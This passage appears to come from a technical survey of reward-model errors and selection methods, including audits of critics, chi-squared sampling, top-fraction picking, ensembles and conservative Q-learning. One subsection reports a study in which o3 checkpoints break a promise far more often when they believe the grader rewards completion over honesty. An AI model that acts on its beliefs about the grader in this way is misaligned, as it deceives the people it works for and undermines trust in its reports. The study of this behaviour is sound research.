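Take maths answers that must be in the required format and also be correct. One critic checks only the format, but the test, or *audit*, measures how well its scores separate fully successful answers from all failures. Let $q$ be the share of failures that already have the right format. The critic's AUROC in this audit is

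$$(1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

$A_{\text{own}}$ is the critic's AUROC against answers with the wrong format, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is its AUROC against answers that have the right format but are otherwise wrong. A perfect format checker has $A_{\text{own}} = 1$ and $A_{\text{cross}} = 0.5$, because it can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one in the same format. Its audit result is $1 - q/2$, which falls towards chance as the generator learns the format.

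Cieślak and Łubiński observed this on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the right format | 42% | 98% |
| Fully successful answers | 30% | 65% |
| Critic's AUROC in the audit | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| Critic's AUROC against wrong formats | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Audit result for a perfect format checker | 0.922 | 0.519 |

The critic was still almost perfect at its own job, but the audit suggested that it had become useless.

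The audit can rank a worse critic above a better one. In a simulated engine-design task, a perfect feasibility check got 0.515, while a learned critic that sometimes misjudged feasibility got 0.532. The learned critic's scores contained a little information about the other requirement, the engine's mass, and 97% of the failures were already feasible. By the formula above, the audit ranks the learned critic higher whenever $q$ exceeds 0.64.

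In another experiment, retraining critics in response to such an audit made them worse. Language models proposed programs for analysing heart signals, and the critics judged whether each program would fit a device's limits on time and memory. Cieślak and Łubiński retrained the critics on the improved generators' outputs, labelled by overall success, and tested how well they still recognised programs that broke the limits. AUROC fell from a perfect 1.00 to between 0.88 and 0.91 for neural networks and to between 0.52 and 0.57 for decision trees. When the retrained critics filtered 16 candidates, the share of selected programs that broke the limits rose by 1 to 6 percentage points.

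Correct labels for the device limits prevented most of the damage, but the AUROC of one group of decision trees still fell to 0.77 because the improved generator produced too few violations to learn from. Adding an equal number of candidates from the original generator restored the AUROC to 1.00. Labelling more of the new failures instead would be inefficient, because at $q = 0.97$ only three in every 100 are relevant to the critic's task.

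A poor audit result can also reflect a real failure of the critic. In one test, a generator without limits on its designs learned to produce designs that its critic wrongly scored as feasible. The critic predicted a 99.99% chance of feasibility, but only 1.8% of the designs were feasible. The overall audit can't distinguish this failure from a perfect critic facing an improved generator, but a direct test on labelled violations can. The retraining experiments used small critics and a single engineering benchmark, so the damage may be much larger or smaller for large language models.

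### Acting on beliefs about the grader

In the cases so far, training makes overrated solutions more common even if the generator has no concept of a critic. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a different tendency, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained copies on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. In one coding test, each model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed to finish. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time after training on those in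 which it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. The researchers changed what the models believed about the grader and OpenAI's leadership without rewarding either behaviour, which distinguishes this tendency from accidental exploitation. A model can also learn one narrow trick, such as always skipping difficult tests, without this broader tendency.

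## Which methods reduce the loss, and at what cost?

Most remedies make the system less likely to act on a high score. They reduce the loss when the critic overrates a candidate, but they can also make the system pass over a candidate whose high score is accurate. Checking more candidates against the true return avoids this trade-off, but the checks require additional resources.

### Subtracting a margin for error

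Suppose a developer knows a width $w(y)$ for each candidate, and the critic's error on that candidate is never larger than its width. The simplest form of pessimism picks the candidate with the highest $\hat r(y) - w(y)$. Then

$$r(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat y) - w(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(y_{\text{best}}) - w(y_{\text{best}}) \;\ge\; r(y_{\text{best}}) - 2w(y_{\text{best}}).$$

The outer inequalities follow from the widths, and the middle one follows from the selection rule. The selection loss is therefore at most $2w(y_{\text{best}})$, however wrong the critic is about the other candidates. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, the good answer scored 0.978 with an error of 0.022, and the worthless flawed answer scored 1 with an error of 1. Subtracting widths of those sizes leaves 0.956 and 0, so the system picks the good answer. The bound on the loss is 0.044, compared with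 2 when the bound uses the largest error in the pool.

Subtracting the same width from every candidate's score doesn't change which one is chosen, so pessimism helps only if the developer knows where the critic is unreliable. One overrated candidate with too small a width is enough to break the guarantee. Random errors also require large widths. If the errors are normal, covering all $N$ candidates with probability $1-\delta$ takes widths of about $\sqrt{2\log(2N/\delta)}$ standard deviations, or 4.6 for 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence.

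The drawback is that this method can reject good candidates that look uncertain. An excellent program that scores 0.9 with a width of 0.5 ranks below an ordinary one that scores 0.5 with a width of 0.05.

### Penalising distance from the generator

Nobody knows such widths for essays or programs. But the average critic error on delivered solutions is at most $\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2}$, so the coefficient $C^\pi$ can act as a width for a whole distribution. Huang and colleagues use this in a method that aims for the distribution

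$$\pi_\beta = \arg\max_\pi\; \hat J(\pi) - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\left(C^\pi - 1\right).$$

The penalty is $\beta$ times their version of the *chi-squared divergence*, a measure of distance from the base distribution. The solution has a simple form:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\}.$$

The system never delivers a candidate that scores below the threshold $\lambda$. Above it, the factor by which a candidate's probability changes increases linearly with its score.

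To sample from this distribution, the system draws $N$ candidates and finds the $\lambda$ that makes the factor average 1 over them. It then goes through $N$ more candidates in order. It accepts each with a probability equal to its factor divided by the largest possible factor, $(R_{\max}-\lambda)/\beta$, and returns the first one it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one further draw without any selection. (The experiments reused the first $N$ candidates and fell back on best-of-N instead.)

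Here is what the rule does with the three kinds of answer, given the exact $\lambda$:

| $\beta$ | Good answers delivered | Flawed answers delivered | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 0.01% | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.05% | 0.02 |
| 0.003 | 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.001 |
| 0.00001 | 89% | 11% | 0.11 |
| 0.000001 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 |

A large $\beta$ keeps the output close to the generator's, while a very small one lets the flawed answer dominate the output. At $\beta = 0.003$, the system accepts every flawed answer and 58% of the good ones, and needs about 17 draws on average. A larger pool doesn't change these proportions, whereas best-of-N lost 0.39 with 10,000 candidates.

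The guarantee follows from the three-part split used for trained generators. The critic error on the target is at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}\varepsilon^2}$. Since $\pi_\beta$ maximises the penalised score, the target's average score is higher by at most $\frac{\beta}{2}(C^{\pi^\star} - C^{\pi_\beta})$. The critic error on the delivered solutions is at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi_\beta}\varepsilon^2}$, which never exceeds $\frac{\beta}{2}C^{\pi_\beta} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$. Adding the three parts cancels $C^{\pi_\beta}$:

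$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\pi_\beta) \;\le\; \sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\beta\,C^{\pi^\star}}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}}$, the right-hand side is $2\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}\varepsilon^2}$, which matches, up to a constant factor, the lower bound for any selection rule. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a coverage coefficient $C^{\pi^\star} = 10$, the right-hand side is about 0.06.

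Huang and colleagues prove the same bound, up to constants, for the real procedure once $N$ is larger than about $(R_{\max}/\beta)\log(R_{\max}/(\beta\varepsilon))$. Beyond that point, adding candidates can't raise the loss above the bound. Accuracy may still fall as $N$ grows if the loss starts below the bound. Ignoring constants, the procedure needs about 3,300 candidates in the running example, compared with 280 for best-of-N at its best setting.

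The ideal $\beta$ depends on the critic's error and the coverage coefficient, and developers rarely know either. The method also tends to miss very rare successes. At $\beta = 0.003$, it raises an answer's probability by a factor of at most about 17, so a one-in-a-million success is still very unlikely to be selected, even from a pool of ten million answers.

A KL penalty of the right strength also lost only 0.001 on this example. But it multiplies each candidate's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the candidate's score. According to Huang and colleagues, on some problems no strength of KL penalty achieves the guarantee above, and sampling from the resulting distribution can take exponentially many candidates.

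### What the sampler gained on school maths

Huang and colleagues compared the sampler with best-of-N on GSM8K, using four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the relative change in accuracy from the generator alone.

| Generator and method | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, sampler | +0.9% | +5.6% | +12.0% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini, best-of-N | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
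| Llama-3-3B, sampler | +5.2% | +14.4% | +27.5% | +29.7% |
| Llama-3-3B, best-of-N | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| Mistral-7B, sampler | +4.2% | +25.4% | +57.3% | +53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, best-of-N | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |

With the weakest critic, OASST, best-of-N did worse than no selection, but the sampler did not. With ArmoRM and Mistral-7B, the sampler fell about ten points short of the possible gain.

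The comparison favours the sampler, because the sampler used the best $\beta$ for each case while best-of-N used a fixed pool of 8,192 candidates. Sriraman and Block object that a well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better in these experiments, either in accuracy or in the number of candidates it needed. Block co-wrote both papers. The sampler protects against an oversized pool, but $\beta$ still needs tuning. Huang and colleagues find $\beta$ easier to set because the sampler's accuracy rarely falls as $N$ grows.

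### Drawing at random from the top

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule. The system sorts the $N$ candidates by score and picks one at random from the top $\lceil N/M\rceil$. With up to $M$ candidates this is ordinary best-of-N. With more, the rule makes no answer more than about $M$ times as likely as the generator does. The loss in win rate satisfies

$$W(\pi^\star) - W(\hat\pi_M) \;\lesssim\; \mathcal E_M(\pi^\star\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac1N.$$

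Only the last term depends on $N$, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The rule needs no threshold calculation or rejection step. Sriraman and Block also prove that on some problems the chi-squared sampler's loss in win rate is arbitrarily many times larger than the rule's, even with the best $\beta$.

The critic in the earlier example ranked everything perfectly except for a worthless top 1%. With that critic, best-of-N's average return peaked at 0.81 with ten candidates and fell almost to zero by 1,000. A random pick from the top seventh of a large pool averages 0.86, which is better than best-of-N achieves at any pool size. But a random pick from the top hundredth returns almost nothing, so the right $M$ depends on the critic's errors.

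The rule treats the top seventh of candidates alike, so it gives up the very best ones. With a perfect critic, its choices average 0.93, while best-of-1,000 gets 0.999. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice except where a developer needs a guarantee that more candidates won't make the result worse.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The sampler and the top-fraction rule treat any two answers with the same score alike. *Caution*, Yu and colleagues' method, gives each answer its own penalty. They train a small network to reproduce one layer of the reward model's internal features on the generator's answers to practice questions. The network predicts these features well for typical answers and badly for unusual ones. Caution subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each answer's score, then picks the answer with the highest result. Training requires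 practice questions but not their correct answers.

Each cell in the table gives the accuracy at the best pool size, followed by the accuracy with 512 candidates. The small network learned only from answers to GSM8K questions.

| Benchmark | Critic alone | Critic with caution | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
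| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

Yu and colleagues report a relative gain of 15.5% on GSM8K, comparing caution at its best pool size with the critic alone with 512 candidates. When both use 512 candidates, the gain is 9.6 percentage points, which is still large.

On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the critic and choosing the most typical answer worked best. Much of the benefit of caution there may come from relying less on a bad critic. The main experiments used a single, weak critic, so they don't show how much caution would help with a strong one.

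Caution worked less well with a better feature predictor. The larger networks had about half the prediction error of the smaller ones, but accuracy with 512 candidates was lower, at 78% to 80% compared with 81% to 82%. Yu and colleagues explain that a network can become so good at predicting the features of unusual answers that its error no longer identifies them. Accuracy also depended on which features the network predicted. When the small network learned to predict a random network's features instead, accuracy with 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%.

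The penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is, not the critic's error, so the guarantee of twice the width doesn't apply. It may be large for an original correct proof and zero for a wrong answer in a familiar style. In one published example, the critic ranked a long wrong answer first out of 1,000 and caution moved it to 996th, probably because the answer wasn't in the required format. The penalty's weight also needs tuning, though on GSM8K any value from 0.6 to 0.8 worked well.

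### Setting the strength of selection for each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, choose how cautious to be by looking at the highest scores for each prompt. Their method scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and picks a candidate at random with weight

$$\left[1 + (\alpha-1)\frac{\hat r(y)}{T}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, this becomes $e^{\hat r(y)/T}$, a soft version of best-of-N. At $\alpha = 2$, it is linear in $\hat r(y)$. With $T = 0.1$, a candidate that scores 1 is 148 times as likely as one that scores 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.8 times as likely under the linear one.

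To set $\alpha$, the method measures how closely the top scores approach the maximum. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest, it computes

$$\hat\kappa = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}.$$

Suppose $K = 10$, $\kappa_0 = 0.1$ and the eleventh-highest score is 0.80. If the top ten all score 0.90, $\alpha$ is 1.87 and the choice is cautious. If they all score 0.81, $\alpha$ is 1.34.

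Hsu and colleagues tested pools of up to 1,024 candidates on maths, multiple-choice and chat tasks. They report that their method avoided the decline best-of-N shows in large pools and reached a higher peak than the linear rule alone. For some pairs of generator and critic, it only matched the fixed rule that suited that pair.

The method's diagnosis may be wrong. Scores crowd near the maximum when the critic overrates many answers, but also when the question is easy and many answers are right. Gui and colleagues tried a related measure, the spread of the highest scores, and it was worse than chance at predicting where a smaller pool would help. The published algorithm also has no threshold like the $\lambda$ of Huang and colleagues. At $\alpha = 2$, a candidate that scores 1 is therefore never more than twice as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5, so the method loses most of the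 benefit of a good critic.

The method needs no true returns to compute $\hat\kappa$, but developers have to validate $T$, $K$ and $\kappa_0$. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and misleading when the scores form several clusters.

### Tuning with true outcomes

HedgeTune, from Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, sets the strength of selection from a sample of answers with both critic scores and true returns. It converts the scores to quantiles $u$ and looks for the strength at which a little more selection no longer changes the average true return. For best-of-N, with $r(u)$ as the true return at quantile $u$, the condition is

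$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1 + N\log u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0,$$

which a standard root-finder solves quickly. For soft best-of-N, the best temperature makes the covariance between quantile and true return zero among the selected answers.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and altered the true returns of the 5% with the highest scores, so that within this group a higher score meant a lower true return. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N at the tuned temperature had a true return about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on preferences labelled by a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning found the peak in true return wherever there was one, and where the critic was consistently wrong, the best setting gave its scores no weight.

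The search assumes that the true return has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state this for any bounded true return, but it can fail if the curve $Q$ from the earlier section turns more than once. Suppose answers in the bottom half of scores are worth 0, the next 45% are worth 0.5, the next 4.9% are worth 0, and the top 0.1% are worth 1. The average return is then 0.38 with four candidates, 0.08 with 65 and 0.63 with 1,000. A root-finder could stop at four candidates and miss the best answers.

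HedgeTune also needs true returns for the kinds of answer selected from large pools. With 1,000 candidates, the selected answer usually scores in the top 0.1%, and a calibration set of a few hundred random answers probably contains none that score so high. HedgeTune's result, like the held-out caps that Gui and colleagues set, may not carry over to another generator.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

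An *ensemble* is a group of critics that start from different random weights or learn from different samples of the data. Where they disagree, at least some must be wrong, so the disagreement can stand in for a width. The system then uses

$$\hat r_{\text{pess}}(y) = \bar r(y) - \beta\,s(y),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $s$ the standard deviation between critics. With two critics and $\beta = 1$, this is simply the lower of the two scores, a common choice in robot training.

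Critics that learn from the same data often make the same mistakes. If each critic's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average of $k$ critics has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

If the correlation between critics' errors is $\rho = 0.5$, averaging ten critics reduces the typical error by 26%, and the reduction can't exceed 29% however many critics are used. Disagreement between critics reveals only the errors they don't share. If every critic overrates a polished but broken program by 0.5, they agree, so the penalty for disagreement is zero.

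Disagreement can also cause too much pessimism. When a critic learns from its own predictions, the penalty enters every update and accumulates. If the critics always disagree by 0.01, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\beta$ is 1, their values end up 0.99 too low. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and Cygan, 2024) shows that pessimism reduces the error only if the critics overestimate, and increases it if they already underestimate. In the paper's tests on simulated robots, a pessimistic algorithm did much better than an optimistic one at controlling a humanoid, but much worse at controlling a one-legged hopper.

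Nauman and colleagues therefore set aside a small share of the agent's experience and adjust $\beta$ during training to fit it. Across 20 tasks, with ten runs each, their method improved performance and had the smallest critic error of the adjustment methods they compared. It leaves less data for training, although this mattered less as training went on. The check doesn't remove errors the critics share either, because it compares their scores with one real reward plus their own prediction of later rewards.

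The method in *CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026), built for training simulated robots, uses a third critic to review the first two critics' choice. For each training target, it proposes several actions and ranks them by the first two critics' average score minus a multiple of their disagreement. It shortens this list only when the gap between the top action and the first excluded one is large compared with the disagreement. The third critic then helps to pick an action from the list. The method takes the lower of the third critic's score for that action and the first two critics' average, and moves the ordinary training target part of the way towards it. The move is smaller when the critics disagree, and it shrinks to zero by a set point in training.

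Zou and colleagues added CARE-VI to three standard algorithms and compared it with the unmodified algorithms and two other ways of improving the targets. Each cell shows the average return with CARE-VI, followed by the best average return among the alternatives.

| Algorithm | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 2,264 / 2,115 | 5,586 / 4,682 | 16,018 / 15,563 | 5,316 / 4,930 |
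| TD3 | 3,527 / 3,460 | 6,366 / 4,858 | 14,279 / 13,812 | 5,522 / 5,146 |
| TD7 | 2,538 / 2,482 | 8,512 / 8,487 | 17,851 / 17,693 | 6,465 / 5,642 |

CARE-VI had the highest average return in all 12 comparisons, but each average covers only three runs and several leads are small. On Hopper with TD7, its lead was 56, while the standard deviation across runs was 413. The result on Ant with TD3 is much clearer. Removing any one of CARE-VI's three main parts lowered the return by 4% to 5% on average.

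The method requires a third critic, extra scoring for every target, and many settings, including a minimum level of uncertainty. Zou and colleagues include this minimum because disagreement between the two ranking critics can't reveal an error they share. A fixed minimum covers such errors only if they are small. The cap on the recorded value may also keep an action's value too low when the first two critics underrate it, even if the third scores it correctly.

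### Training the critic to score unfamiliar actions lower

Conservative value learning builds the pessimism into the critic itself. The best-known version, conservative Q-learning, uses the same training objective as the conservative design critic of Trabucco and colleagues, with actions in place of designs. Let $\pi_D$ be the distribution of actions in the recorded data for a state, $\mu$ the distribution that the current policy prefers, $t$ the usual training target and $\alpha$ the weight of the penalty. For a critic that can set every score separately, and actions that appear in the data, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

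$$\hat Q(s,a) = t(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

The reduction is larger the more often the policy takes an action relative to how often that action appears in the data. Averaged over the policy's actions, it equals $\alpha(C^\mu - 1)$, where $C^\mu$ compares the policy with the data. Apart from a factor of two, this is the same chi-squared penalty as before, but the critic now applies it during training.

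The method requires choosing $\alpha$, though not estimating a width. Suppose a good action makes up 1% of the recorded actions and the policy always takes it. At $\alpha = 0.005$, the method lowers that action's score by about 0.5, which may be enough for a mediocre but common action to score higher. The penalty also doesn't correct errors on actions that the data cover well. If the recorded rewards are wrong, the critic learns the wrong values, and the penalty is close to zero wherever the policy behaves like the data.

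### Checking the candidates that the critic selects

New measurements of true outcomes can correct errors that all the critics share. The simplest way to use them is to test the few highest-scoring candidates and deliver the best. In the earlier Gaussian example, with 100 candidates and critic errors as variable as the true returns, the critic's top choice has an average true return of 1.77, compared with 2.51 for the best candidate. Testing the top two raises the average to about 2.07, and testing the top five raises it to about 2.3, which recovers roughly 70% of the selection loss.

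Rare, large errors can be even easier to catch. In a pool of 10,000, the flawed answer from the three-answer example caused a loss of 0.39. Testing the top three candidates reduces the loss to about 0.014, because a pool rarely contains three flawed answers.

Testing only a few of the top-ranked candidates can fail when many bad ones rank at the top. With the critic whose top 1% is worthless, a pool of 1,000 has about ten worthless candidates ranked above the first good one. Testing the top five usually finds no good candidate, while testing the top 20 almost always finds one worth about 0.99. A developer who tests only the top few could wrongly conclude that the generator can't produce anything better.

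Each outcome can also become training data. A developer would have to label about 100,000 random answers to have a 99% chance of seeing the flawed answer at least once. Labelling only the critic's top choice from each of ten separate pools of 10,000 gives the same chance with ten labels. The generator still has to write 100,000 answers, so this method is worthwhile when answers are much easier to generate than to check.

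Retraining the critic on the winners alone is risky because they may no longer include the ordinary failures it must also recognise. In Cieślak and Łubiński's engineering experiments, adding correctly labelled candidates from the original generator solved this problem.
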